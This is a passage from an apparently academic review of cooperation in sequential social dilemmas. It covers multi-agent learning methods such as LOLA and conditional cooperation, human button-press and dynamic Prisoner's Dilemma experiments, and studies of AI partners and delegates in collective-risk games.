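Two crews on opposite shores of a lake can't watch each other's nets. For this case the same two researchers proposed a simpler rule, which they call consequentialist conditional cooperation. In Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, an agent looks only at its own average reward. It cooperates while that average is above

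$$(1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD}$$

and defects otherwise. Here ρ_CC is what it would earn per step if both cooperated, ρ_CD is what it would earn by cooperating with a defector, and α between 0 and 1 sets its leniency. If those rates are 3 and 1, an agent with α = 0.05 defects once its average falls to 2.9, while one with α = 0.5 waits until it falls to 2.

In their game Fishery, young fish appear on one side of a lake and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature fish is worth 3, so cooperating means letting the young ones pass. Agents using the rule cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped being generous to defectors, although they never saw the far side of the lake.

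The rule is weaker when harm is rare and random. In ordinary Pong it worked about as well as tit-for-tat between policies. The researchers then changed the penalty for conceding a point from a guaranteed 2 to a 10 per cent chance of 20, which is the same on average. In games of 1,000 steps, a partner of the rule-following agent now scored 5.7 points more by always defecting than by always cooperating. A partner of the tit-for-tat agent still scored 2.5 points more by cooperating, because that agent responded to expected harm rather than to harm that had already occurred. Many real environmental risks are closer to the second version of Pong.

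Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the rule works in the long run, but only in games where the long-run average reward doesn't depend on the starting state. This condition excludes any resource that can collapse permanently. On the lake with the fragile stock, an agent that waits for its income to fall before responding may act only after the stock has collapsed.

### Reciprocity in a group

Both methods above were built for two players. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended reciprocity to five by training one selfish agent, the *innovator*, alongside four *imitators*. Imitators learn from their own rewards plus a penalty for being more or less considerate than the innovator:

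$$-\left(N_{\text{imitator}} - N_{\text{innovator}}\right)^2$$

N stands for "niceness". An imitator learns to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions raises or lowers the imitator's own expected future reward, then adds up these estimates, giving older actions less weight. It applies the same estimates to its own behaviour. This produces degrees of cooperation without training separate cooperative and defecting policies beforehand.

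The imitators have to respond within an episode. If they only drifted towards the innovator's style over many episodes, the innovator could not learn that its own overpicking had caused theirs. When the imitators responded this quickly, groups did better than selfish agents in both Harvest and Cleanup. When the researchers removed the imitators and continued training, the innovator went back to free-riding, which shows that its cooperation had depended on their responses.

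In Coins, the imitators did better than selfish agents but did not reach the near-perfect cooperation that Lerer and Peysakhovich had achieved. This may be because the imitators matched an average of past behavior that gave less weight to older actions, while Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent switched sharply between two policies. The niceness estimates also depend on the assumption that all players have the same abilities and payoffs.

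The imitators resist one selfish learner, the innovator. But the design largely avoids the problem of deciding whom to blame in a group, because all four imitators respond to one designated player. If two of the five players were selfish, each imitator would have to decide which of them to match, and a careful innovator might suffer for the other's actions.

### Shaping what the partner learns

Lerer and Peysakhovich's newcomer learned to cooperate from a partner whose strategy was fixed. *Opponent shaping* is meant to let an agent learn, through its own training, to teach its partners in this way. The best-known early method is LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, by Jakob Foerster and colleagues (2018).

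An ordinary learner adjusts its policy settings θ₁ to increase its value V₁(θ₁, θ₂), taking the partner's settings θ₂ as given. A LOLA agent assumes that the partner is about to take a learning step too, and increases

$$V_1\!\left(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \eta\,\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial \theta_2}\right)$$

The added term is the expected change in the partner's policy, and η is the size of the partner's learning step. Since V₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can choose a policy that makes the partner's next update benefit the agent.

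In a simple example, an agent and its partner repeat a donation game in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2. The partner cooperates with probability p each round. The agent cooperates with some base probability, which rises by r if the partner cooperated in the previous round, so r measures how strongly the agent reciprocates. Each additional time the partner cooperates, it loses 1 and gains 2r on average in the next round, so it learns to increase p if r is above 1/2.

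An ordinary selfish agent never raises r. A higher r means more frequent cooperation, which costs it p per unit of r, and it ignores any effect on the partner. For a LOLA agent, working out the same derivative gives

$$-p + \eta\,(5 - 4r)$$

With p = 0.5, r = 0.25 and η = 0.2, this is +0.3, so the agent becomes more reciprocal.

The one-stage version has no earlier round to respond to, so the partner learns to cooperate less whatever the agent does. Opponent shaping therefore needs repeated or extended interaction.

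The outcome also depends on the learning step η that the agent assumes for its partner. If the partner already cooperates 90 per cent of the time and r = 0.5, the derivative is −0.3 with η = 0.2, and the agent starts to reciprocate less. With η = 0.5, the derivative is +0.6, and the agent reciprocates more. A wrong guess about how fast the partner learns can undo the cooperation that shaping produced.

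Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the game Coins as well as in matrix games. But as Lerer and Peysakhovich note, LOLA requires the partner's learning rule to be known and the interaction to last long enough for the partner to learn. Shaping a partner's learning offers no direct way to change a newcomer with a fixed selfish policy, because that newcomer isn't learning.

Later methods have tried to avoid assuming a particular learning rule. Some let one agent observe many of its partner's updates and learn how to influence them, but this requires a strict division between partners that learn quickly and an observer that learns slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, avoid both assumptions by using sequence models, which are networks that can adapt to the history of an interaction without changing their parameters.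 They train these models with ordinary reinforcement learning against a varied set of partners. The models learn to infer what kind of partner they face and to respond in the way that earns them the most. Because each model adapts within an episode, its partners can shape how it adapts.

Weis and colleagues consider this a scalable path to cooperation. Training with varied partners should also help protect the agent from selfish newcomers, because a model that has met defectors can learn to stop cooperating with them. But the most profitable response to an unconditional cooperator is to exploit it, so this training doesn't make the agent considerate. In a game like Harvest, the agent would still have to identify, before the apples ran out, which of several players had caused a shortage.

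## Laboratory experiments: how people behave when choices have delayed effects

A simulated agent can play a game for millions of steps while it learns, but a laboratory volunteer has about an hour and may not work out how earlier choices affected later payoffs. Volunteers also have to guess whether they can trust their partners. Experiments in which people play alone remove the problem of trust, because there is no partner to exploit them.

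### One person and two buttons

Mu and colleagues' evidence that people behave differently over many steps comes from an experiment of this kind. Sims and colleagues asked 12 students to press one of two buttons 800 times. Each press won either 2 cents or nothing. One button was the maximizing choice and the other the meliorating choice, although the students saw only the labels "Left" and "Right". If n of a student's last ten presses were on the maximizing button, the chances of winning on the next press were

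$$P_{\text{max}} = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{n}{10} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{mel}} = \frac{1}{3}+\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{n}{10}$$

Compared with the other button, the meliorating button always raised the chance of winning on the current press by 1/3, but lowered it by 1/15 on each of the next ten presses. On average, each press of it therefore gained the student a third of a win immediately and lost two-thirds of a win later. A student who always maximized could expect to earn $10.67, and one who always meliorated could expect $5.33. The students knew that their choices affected their earnings and that they could win between about $5 and $11, but they did not know how past presses changed the odds.

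On average, the 12 participants chose the maximizing button 46 per cent of the time and earned $7.72. Seven clearly favoured melioration, three favoured maximizing, and two had no clear preference. The group did not improve significantly during the session.

Psychologists have often attributed melioration to impatience, but this is doubtful here because the students received all their money at the end. A win on the first press was paid no sooner than a win on the last. Even a student who discounted every press separately would have needed a discount factor below about 0.87 per press to prefer the meliorating button. At about 3.4 seconds per press, that means valuing a win one minute later at about 8 per cent of a win now. However, some people may enjoy seeing a win, apart from the money. Sims and colleagues cite studies in which people recovering from drug addiction and people with high impulsivity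 scores meliorated more than others.

The experiment is also weak support for Mu and colleagues' claim. It had no one-stage version for comparison, and the meliorating button would be the right choice for someone with a single press. If the students who kept choosing it across 800 presses made a mistake, it was that they didn't behave differently when the decision stretched over many steps.

### Feedback about the best strategy

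If people meliorate because they don't know how much more they could earn, feedback should help. Neth, Sims and Gray tested this in *Melioration Despite More Information* with 22 students, who each made 500 presses and earned 3 cents per win. After every 10 or every 100 presses, a screen compared what the student had earned with what the best strategy would have earned. Nineteen of the 22 still clearly favoured melioration. Students earned $6.77 on average with frequent feedback and $6.57 with infrequent feedback, compared with an expected $10 for always maximizing.

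This feedback could discourage people from switching to the better strategy. The screen gave the best result for ten presses as 20 cents. A student who had been meliorating constantly would earn about 10 cents in ten presses. If that student then switched completely to the maximizing button, the next ten presses would earn only about 9 cents, because n would have to build up from zero.

A year later, the same researchers tested feedback about future winnings. In *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, Neth, Sims and Gray (2006) gave 20 students a message after every ten presses, comparing what they could expect to win if they continued as before with what they could expect from the best strategy, over either the next 20 presses or the rest of the session. Another ten students got no message.

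| Period covered by the message | Favoured maximizing | No clear preference | Favoured meliorating | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 1 | 1 | 8 | $7.27 |
| Next 20 presses | 2 | 1 | 7 | $7.81 |
| Rest of session | 3 | 2 | 5 | $8.18 |

The longer outlook seems to have helped, but with ten students per group the differences were not statistically significant. Three students in the last group found the best strategy within 80 presses and then rarely left it, while most of the others kept meliorating. The messages showed how much the best strategy would earn but not which button to press.

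The form of the payoff may matter more than feedback. Neth and colleagues describe four earlier experiments in which people faced the same kind of choice. People found the best strategy when their recent choices changed the size of each payoff. They meliorated when those choices changed the probability of winning, although less so if the payoffs were losses or if they could explore the task beforehand. Impatience can't easily explain this difference, since both kinds of payoff required giving up something now for more later. A better explanation is that people can see a payoff shrink, but can't tell from a handful of wins and losses that a probability has fallen from 67 to 60 per cent.

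In *Strategies using recent feedback lead to matching or maximising behaviours*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues also found that recent feedback easily sways people. They suggest giving people informative cues that attach a clear immediate outcome to the better option, much as the inequity penalties did for the agents in Hughes and colleagues' simulations.

### What an ideal learner would conclude

Sims and colleagues asked whether somebody who reasoned perfectly would have done any better with the same information. They built a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of hypotheses and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. The model had to learn three things:

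1. How many past presses affect the odds, from none to ten.
2. Which sequences of past presses amount to the same situation. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of ten presses, but only 11 situations that differ in their odds.
3. The chance of winning with each button in each situation.

The researchers fed the model each student's presses and wins. For roughly the first 200 presses, the most probable hypothesis was that past presses had no effect, which would make the meliorating button the better choice. For about half the students, the evidence they had seen after 400 presses still made constant maximizing look like the worst strategy. The model also favoured melioration when it chose the presses itself, although its objective was to maximize its total winnings.

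If the model pressed the two buttons equally often at random, it needed more than 20,000 presses to learn that maximizing was better. A person would need close to 24 hours in the laboratory to press that many times. Pressing the maximizing button three-quarters of the time didn't help, because the occasional press of the other button then nearly always won, which made that button look even better. Long runs on one button were far more informative. If the model repeated its last choice three times out of four, it could learn the true odds in about the time the students had, but nothing in the task gave the students a reason to try this.

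Sims and colleagues conclude that melioration can be a rational choice for someone who wants the highest total but doesn't know how the environment works. They also offer another possible explanation for the findings on impulsivity, which is that impulsive people may switch buttons more and so learn less about what a steady strategy would earn.

The argument shows that melioration alone isn't evidence of short-sightedness, but it is less convincing as an account of how people learn. As Sims and colleagues acknowledge, a model with different starting assumptions could behave differently. People tend to expect straight-line relationships, for example, which would have been the right guess here. The three students who found the best strategy did so within 80 presses, whether through luck or better guesses, while the model needed thousands. In other studies, hints about the rules increased maximizing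 but never eliminated melioration. That might reflect a remaining pull towards immediate wins, but it might also reflect slow learning, since even when the model was given the information that the number of recent maximizing choices mattered, it needed several thousand presses to learn the odds accurately.

### One-stage and repeated play between two people

With a second player, people can fail to reach a good outcome even if they understand the game perfectly, because each may expect the other to defect. Some people still cooperate in a single anonymous round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though there is no later round in which the other player could reward them for it.

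There is much more evidence about repeated play, which Vespa and Wilson (2018) summarize in *Experimenting with the Transition Rule in Dynamic Games*, drawing on a survey by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette. People cooperate more when another round is more likely and when cooperation pays better, as game theory predicts. They cooperate less when they know which round will be the last than when the game ends at random. Vespa and Wilson (2017) report in *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games* that always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat account for most of what people do in these games.

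These experiments usually replace discounting with a chance that the game ends after each round. If the game has a 75 per cent chance of continuing, a payoff one round later is worth 0.75 times as much in expectation, as it would be with a discount factor of 0.75. Players are paid by the end of the session, so their own patience hardly matters. This makes the theory easier to test, but it also means that the experiments provide little evidence about people who have to wait months or years for the benefits of cooperation.

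### When two players can change the state

To find out what happens when the payoffs can change, Vespa and Wilson (2015), in *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection*, added a second state to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their payoffs, in US cents, were:

| State | Both cooperate | Lone cooperator | Lone defector | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 30 | 125 | 60 |
| High | 200 | 130 | 280 | 190 |

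Each game started in the low state and moved to the high state after both players cooperated. It returned to the low state only if both players defected in the high one. The students received full instructions and played 15 games with randomly matched partners. After each round, the game had a 75 per cent chance of continuing. To collect enough data, the researchers had everybody play at least five rounds and revealed afterwards which rounds counted for payment.

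This game has only one equilibrium in which both players use the same Markov strategy, meaning a strategy that depends only on the current state. In it, the players cooperate in the low state and defect in the high one, so they alternate between the two states and earn a weighted average of 139 cents per round, with earlier rounds counting for more. They would earn 175 cents if they always cooperated. But a player who defects alone in the high state gains 80 cents and the state stays high, so players can sustain cooperation there only if they respond to defection.

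In the last five games, students cooperated in a little over half of the high-state rounds. Vespa and Wilson then estimated which mixture of ten or so simple strategies best fitted the students' choices. Strategies that produce lasting cooperation when two players use them, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, made up over 60 per cent of the mixture, and the Markov equilibrium strategy made up about a fifth.

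The researchers also changed one feature of the game at a time. When they reduced the temptation to defect in the high state from 280 to 250 cents, the share of strategies aimed at joint cooperation rose to about 70 per cent. When they instead kept the original payoffs and made any defection in the high state return the game to the low state, that share rose to about 91 per cent. Cooperation was also most common in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations when a single defection was enough to make the game worse.

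In another version, the game moved between the two states at random, about as often as it had when players' choices moved it. Cooperation fell from about 75 per cent to about 30 per cent in the low state, and to just under 10 per cent in the high state. However, joint cooperation in the high state was no longer an equilibrium in this version, so the drop doesn't show what people do when only the strength of the incentive changes.

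### The same payoffs with three rules for the state

Vespa and Wilson's 2018 experiment was designed to separate these possibilities. The payoffs in the low state were the same as before. In the high state, each player got 180 if both cooperated and 150 if both defected. If only one defected, the payoffs depended on the version:

- In the *easy* version, the defector got 250 and the cooperator 75.
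- In the *difficult* version, the defector got 300 and the cooperator 25.

The researchers tested each version under three rules for setting the state. Under the first, the state was set at random at the start of each game and never changed. Under the second, each game started in the low state, and the state was redrawn at random in every later round. Under the third, the players' choices changed the state, as in the 2015 experiment.

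The grim-trigger calculation from the one-state game shows why the rule matters. Suppose two players in the high state have been cooperating and one of them considers defecting, after which both will defect for the rest of the game. With a 75 per cent chance of continuing, a game lasts four more rounds on average, counting the current one. The expected earnings from that point on, in cents, are:

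| What moves the state | Keep cooperating | Defect (easy) | Defect (difficult) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 720 | 700 | 750 |
| Chance | 600 | 565 | 615 |
| Players' choices | 720 | 497.5 | 547.5 |

With easy payoffs, continued cooperation is worth more under every rule. With difficult payoffs, it is worth more only when the players' choices move the state, because mutual defection then also sends them back to the low state. In the last five games of each session, students cooperated at these rates:

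| What moves the state | Easy | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 35% |
| Chance | 56% | 38% |
| Players' choices | 63% | 61% |

The rule made little difference when cooperation was an equilibrium under every rule. When the temptation to defect grew, cooperation fell sharply under the first two rules but hardly at all when defection could damage the state. The pattern remained after Vespa and Wilson adjusted for how often each state had occurred.

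Some of this effect was present before the students had any experience. In the first low-state round, 76 per cent of those whose choices could move the state cooperated, with either set of payoffs, compared with between 38 and 64 per cent in the other groups. So people can take a delayed effect into account from a description alone, at least when the rule is as simple as this one. The students with the two buttons had no description and had to discover a more complicated rule by trial and error.

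Despite the overall rate of 61 per cent, pairs had some difficulty cooperating in the high state. Of the pairs that began by cooperating in the low state, 53 per cent were in the high state with both players cooperating in round five when payoffs were easy, but only 32 per cent when payoffs were difficult. The prospect of a worse state more reliably got people to start cooperating than to continue.

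Most of the cooperation depended on what the partner did. In the games where players' choices changed the state, those who had cooperated in the first two rounds cooperated again about 96 per cent of the time if their partner had cooperated too. If the partner had just defected, the rate fell to 24 per cent with easy payoffs and 17 per cent with difficult ones.

### Distrust that spreads from one state to another

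Vespa and Wilson measure how much trust cooperation requires. They consider a player who is choosing between grim trigger and always defecting, and who expects the partner to use one or the other. If the game stays in the low state, grim trigger does better when the player thinks there is more than a 24 per cent chance that the partner will use it too. If two cooperators can move to the high state, the threshold is about 8 per cent, using the payoffs of the 2018 experiment. The chance to reach a better state therefore reduces the trust people need before they risk cooperating.

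Trust can also break down for reasons unrelated to the current game. Where the state never changed, low-state games were identical in the easy and difficult versions of the experiment. Yet in the last five games, both players cooperated in the first round of 55 per cent of low-state games in the easy version and 32 per cent in the difficult one. The gap developed during the session. In their first low-state round, 50 per cent of students in the easy version and 64 per cent in the difficult version had cooperated.

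The difference developed as students also played games in the high state, where the difficult payoffs made cooperation much harder to sustain. Students who happened to play more high-state games early in the session cooperated about 10 percentage points less in later low-state games for each standard deviation of extra exposure. Their partners changed from game to game, so they weren't retaliating against the person who had failed to cooperate with them.

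The effect could also spread within a single game. In games with difficult payoffs, Vespa and Wilson looked at pairs who had both cooperated in a first low-state round and were in the low state again in round five. Both players were still cooperating in 79 per cent of these pairs when the state never changed, but in only 43 per cent when chance moved the game between states. Defection in the high state often ended cooperation in both states, even though cooperating only in the low state would also have been an equilibrium.

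Distrust seems the most natural explanation, although some students may have learned a general habit of defecting without thinking about their partner's intentions. Either way, as Vespa and Wilson suggest, cooperation in a changing environment may depend heavily on the conditions in which it is hardest to maintain. Two crews that manage a small fish stock well might stop cooperating in a season when a large catch is especially tempting, and not resume after the stock declines.

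### Why larger games look different

These results seem to conflict with experiments on games that have many states. Vespa and Wilson cite work by Marco Battaglini and colleagues on public investment and free-riding, in which people's choices changed between versions of the game much as Markov equilibria predict. In Vespa's laboratory version of the fish war, Markov strategies could account for most participants' choices. If people respond only to the size of the stock, they will have trouble avoiding the overfishing that Levhari and Mirman predicted.

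The number of states doesn't explain the difference by itself. In one version of their two-state game, Vespa and Wilson added a random amount of up to a few cents to the payoffs in each round. This raised the number of states from two to 22 and the number of possible Markov strategies from four to about 4.2 million. Students cooperated about as much as without the random amounts, and the Markov equilibrium strategy was slightly less common.

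The researchers also added two states that players could reach only through their own choices, one worse than the low state and one better than the high one. Many students still responded to what their partner had done, but more of them began by defecting and pairs found it harder to settle on cooperation, so their behaviour looked more like a Markov equilibrium. Agreeing on a long path through several states seems to be harder than dealing with a complicated payoff table.

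How players harm one another also matters. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector reduces the other player's payoff at once. In the fish war, one country's catch usually leaves the other's unchanged that season but harms the other country later by shrinking the stock. Economists call this delayed effect a *dynamic externality*. Vespa and Wilson isolated it by making each player's payoff depend only on the state and that player's own choice. In the low state, cooperating paid 100 and defecting paid 125. In the high state, cooperating paid 130, while defecting paid 190 in one version and 280 in another.

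With the payoff of 190, students cooperated less in both states than in the original game. The Markov equilibrium strategy became the most common one, at nearly 30 per cent of the estimated mixture of strategies. This may be because people have less reason to retaliate against a partner who causes them no immediate loss. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate that effect, because joint cooperation in the high state had also become much less attractive. In the original game, it earned the two players a combined 400 cents a round, almost as much as the 410 they could get by taking turns to defect. Now it earned 260, compared with 320 for taking turns. Taking turns is harder to arrange without communication than having both players do the same thing.

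Cooperation is also harder in a real fishery because crews choose how much to catch, rather than between two labelled actions. Crews that are willing to cooperate if others do may still disagree about what a fair catch is and mistake each other's choices for defection.

Markov-like results also don't prove that people ignore the past. Two players who tried to cooperate, failed and then defected for the rest of the game may look much like players who never intended to respond to each other. Small games make it easier to tell the two cases apart, because researchers can see how a player reacts to a partner's first defection. People try conditional cooperation in both small and large games, but it may fail more often in the large ones, which could partly explain the apparent conflict.

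### Impatience, misunderstanding and distrust

People who ruin a shared resource may care too little about the future, not understand how their actions affect the resource, or expect others to ruin it anyway. All three lead to the same overuse, so researchers can't distinguish them in a group experiment that measures only overuse.

In the button experiments, each person plays alone and is paid at the end, so distrust cannot explain their choices and ordinary impatience can explain little. The experiments therefore mainly test whether people can learn how the environment works. Comparing hidden rules with fully explained ones, or payoffs that change visibly with payoffs that change only in probability, is a better way to isolate the role of learning than giving people more feedback about their earnings.

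Vespa and Wilson's experiments largely remove the learning problem by explaining short, simple rules. A fixed chance of continuing also makes the future equally valuable for everyone in the experiment. That leaves a mixture of material incentives and expectations about the partner to explain behavior. The clearest evidence that expectations matter is that people cooperated less in the low state in the difficult version, even though the low-state games were the same in both versions.

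None of these experiments isolates the effect of impatience. Raising the chance that a game continues makes cooperation more profitable, even for people whose preferences haven't changed. A direct test would use the same game and rules for everyone but pay some people their later rewards that day and others after weeks or months. Impatience matters when applying the results to climate policy or fisheries, where the benefits of restraint may take years to arrive.

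Misunderstanding is easier to distinguish from distrust when one person makes the decisions for all the crews on the lake. If that person also overfishes, distrust of the other crews can't be the cause. Yasir and colleagues ran the same test in simulation by giving one policy control of both hunters. If the single decision-maker preserves the fish stock but separate players destroy it, explaining the lake's biology better probably won't save the stock. The crews would need some assurance about one another, such as visible catches or an enforceable limit.

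## Experiments with people and AI: partners, delegates and advisers

Crews that distrust one another need some assurance about what the others will do, and an AI system could help provide it. It could be a predictable partner, or it could fish for a crew under instructions that the crew can't change mid-season. It could also advise the crews or set the rules they fish under. Researchers have tested all these roles with human volunteers, but mostly in games whose payoffs never change. Mu and colleagues propose linking human–AI cooperation with sequential dilemmas in future research.

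### Partners

An algorithm that gets on well with other programs may still fail with people. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, ran 25 algorithms against one another in repeated two-player games with fixed payoffs. Win-stay, lose-shift and a generous form of tit-for-tat did well in Prisoner's Dilemmas but not across the full range of games. The best algorithm overall, S++, works like this:

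1. Work out a set of strategies from the rules of the game. Many of them insist on a particular split of the payoffs and punish a partner who departs from it.
2. Estimate the most each strategy could earn, and set aside those that couldn't reach the current *aspiration level*.
3. Follow one of the remaining strategies for a few rounds.
4. Move the aspiration level towards the average payoff from those rounds, and return to step 2.

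Suppose the aspiration level is 3, the average payoff over the last few rounds was 1, and that average gets a weight of 0.1. The new level is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. S++ therefore starts with a high aspiration level and lowers it slowly. It learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but when it played four repeated games with people, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. People didn't consistently cooperate with each other in these games either.

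Crandall and colleagues then added messages. The new version, S#, uses a fixed list of phrases to tell its partner what it will do under its current strategy, and it drops strategies that conflict with the partner's last proposal. In the final study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, a Prisoner's Dilemma and a turn-taking game through a screen that hid whether their partner was a person or a program. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Pairs of S# programs cooperated even more often. Once S# had established cooperation, it rarely defected, and it usually did what it had announced. Many people defected after cooperation was established or broke promises, and their defections nearly always lowered their own earnings.

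Crandall and colleagues also used a game with several steps per round, in which two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. An early version of S#, which could send messages but not respond to them, earned much more with people when it was allowed to send them. Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) studied a version of this game more closely in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*. A valid set of blocks pays the sum of its numbers, and an invalid set loses money. The most profitable fair arrangement is for the players to alternate who collects the valuable squares. This is risky because the player who gives way first has to trust the other to give way next time. The players can also choose a safer split, which pays both of them less.

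Ten pairs of people who couldn't communicate mostly chose the safer split, and none of them alternated. Ten pairs who could talk often alternated, and people in this group earned $1.08 per round instead of $0.67. Two S# programs often alternated even without communicating. But when S# controlled a robot that gave no signals, people cooperated with it in only about a quarter of the rounds. The rate more than doubled when the robot stated its plans, showed emotion, or did both.

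People's attitude to robots doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In another test, a human assistant sat opposite the participant and secretly picked the blocks that S# chose. The results were similar to those with the silent robot, with significantly more rounds of mutual obstruction than between ordinary pairs, although only ten people took part. S# had at first ruled out the safer split, which silent people preferred, because it paid too little. S# also bargained hard, proposing to keep all the squares for itself in 12 of the 22 games in which it could state its plans. Across the study, the robot earned $0.90 per round while its partners earned $0.61.

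In both block games, a player's choice changes what the other can pick next, so the state matters within a round. But all nine blocks are back on the table when the next round starts, like the lake that refills every year. The games therefore can't show whether an AI partner would help people preserve something they could ruin.

### One conversation with a language model

Ordinary conversation has since replaced the fixed phrases of S#. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs of 30 for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection, 37 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. After each round, the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing, well above the 35 per cent needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation. Most participants knowingly played against the language model GPT-5.2, and each new game began with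 a fresh copy with no memory of earlier games.

| Partner | Communication | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 45% |
| AI | One chat before the first round | 81% |
| AI | A chat before every round | 83% |
| Person | A chat before every round | 69% |

The AI opened by cooperating in about 90 per cent of games or more, with or without chat, so the difference between the two conditions came from the people. A single conversation raised people's rate of cooperation from 49 to 84 per cent. More conversations added less than one percentage point, probably because the AI rarely defected first and there was little to repair. Even without chat, joint cooperation rose from 34 per cent in the first three games to 52 per cent in the last three, so people could also learn from experience that the AI was a reliable partner.

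When people could chat before every round, their most common strategy was tit-for-tat against a person and unconditional cooperation against the AI, each at about 40 per cent. Anwar and Georgalos caution that these strategies are difficult to tell apart because so few games included a defection. The comparison with human partners has another weakness, because the two treatments took place at different universities and people had 120 seconds to chat with the AI but only 40 with each other. The effect of one conversation is too large for these differences to matter much, although the treatment without chat also took place at the other university.

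Many earlier experiments found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people, a gap called the *machine penalty*. Whether it occurs seems to depend on what the machine does and what people can see of it. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment with 1,152 participants that compared selfish, cooperative and fair language-model agents in social dilemmas with communication. People cooperated as much with the fair agents as with other people, even though these agents sometimes broke their promises, but they cooperated less with the other two types. Making an agent as generous as possible may therefore be a poor design.

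In a group, people may not know which member to blame or reward. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and one program in a public-goods game that lasted ten rounds with fixed payoffs. Each player received 100 tokens per round. The group's contributions were multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among all four players, so each token contributed returned only 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it. The program always gave everything, always gave nothing or matched the group's previous average. Participants saw only the group's total. The researchers told some of them that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was human.

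The fourth player's label made no detectable difference, and a statistical test indicated that any effect was below 5 tokens. People gave more when the others had given more in the previous round. Participants then played a one-stage Prisoner's Dilemma with a supposed member of their group, and the label didn't affect how often they cooperated there either. The precision of these results is a little doubtful, because the analysis accounts for differences between individuals but not for how the three people in a group influence each other.

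Whether the program gave everything or nothing also made no significant difference to people's contributions. Hiding individual actions may therefore remove prejudice against an AI member but also make its good example nearly invisible. This matters for designers who want to spread cooperation by placing a few generous agents among people.

### Delegates

A delegate plays in a person's place. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) tested delegates in a game whose state carries over from round to round. Six players start with 40 units each and can give 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's total reaches 120, all players keep what they have left. If the total falls short, everyone has a 90 per cent chance of losing what they have left. A player's next move should therefore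 depend on the total so far, the money left and the number of rounds remaining.

Somebody who gives 20 units in a successful group keeps 20. Somebody who gives nothing in a group that fails can expect to keep only 4. With so much at stake, the main difficulty is to share out the contributions and reach the target. The groups did so at these rates:

| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
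| People | 8 of 12 |
| Agents that people chose from a list of five | 13 of 15 |
| Agents that people programmed | 7 of 8 |
| People and agents together | 11 of 16 |

The samples are small. If choosing an agent made no difference, chance alone would produce an advantage at least as large as the one in the second row about one time in five. The last row is also discouraging for anyone who wants to add good agents to human groups. These agents came from groups that had succeeded, yet the mixed groups did about as well as people alone. Participants also wrongly believed that the agents contributed less than people did.

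The programs that people wrote differed from how people usually play. About 41 per cent of the programs gave more when the rest of the group had given too little, while only about 10 per cent reciprocated by giving more when others gave more. The first group did the opposite of tit-for-tat, which gives less when others give less. In a game with a target, making up a shortfall can be the selfish choice, because it saves everything the player has left.

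Celso de Melo and colleagues (2019) had already found that people cooperated more when they programmed autonomous vehicles than when they drove themselves. They attribute this to planning ahead, which makes the short-term reward for selfishness less prominent and draws attention to wider goals. Fernández Domingos and colleagues similarly suggest that the delegate is a *commitment device*, because its owner can't abandon the plan when defecting becomes tempting or retaliate in anger when somebody else gives nothing.

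In another study that Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe, de Melo's participants acted more fairly through a program than directly, but they were just as fair without the program when they wrote down in advance what they would do in every situation. This suggests that planning matters more than the machine, and that a written form might work as well as an AI agent.

Planning ahead can't be the whole explanation, though, because people sometimes plan to be selfish. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite negotiation experiments in which people programmed agents to be more selfish than people usually are in direct play, and experiments with human delegates in which people chose the representatives who gave away the least. In a one-stage Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish person who plans carefully still plans to defect. Planning helps most when cooperation serves the planner's long-term interest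 and the temptation to defect comes later. This is common in sequential dilemmas and impossible when there is only one decision.

Some people also seem to have planned poorly when choosing their delegates. In the 2022 experiment, people chose the always-give-4 agent more often than a model based on human play had predicted. Over ten rounds, that agent spends its owner's entire endowment, leaving nothing to protect.

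### What a fixed plan costs

A delegate that can't give in to temptation may also be unable to correct a mistake. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) tested this with 460 people in groups of four. The game had the same structure as before, with a target of 80 units and a 50 per cent risk of loss. In some groups, players could give 0, 2 or 4 units in a round, while in others they could give any whole number from 0 to 4. After the first game, the researchers announced an unexpected second one, for which people with delegates could reprogram them.

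With three options, groups with delegates contributed more than groups that played directly, but they didn't succeed significantly more often. With five options, 91 per cent of the groups that played directly reached the target, and groups with delegates succeeded significantly less often. Delegation also produced more inequality within groups.

The averages partly explain why higher contributions may not bring more success. With three options, groups with delegates gave 92 units on average in the first game and just under 80 in the second. The second average was close to the target, but totals varied widely, so many groups fell short. A group that gives 78 units has contributed nearly the full amount and still faces the risk. People who play directly can see in round nine that the group is 4 units short and add them. A delegate can do this only if its owner foresaw the situation and the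 program allows it.

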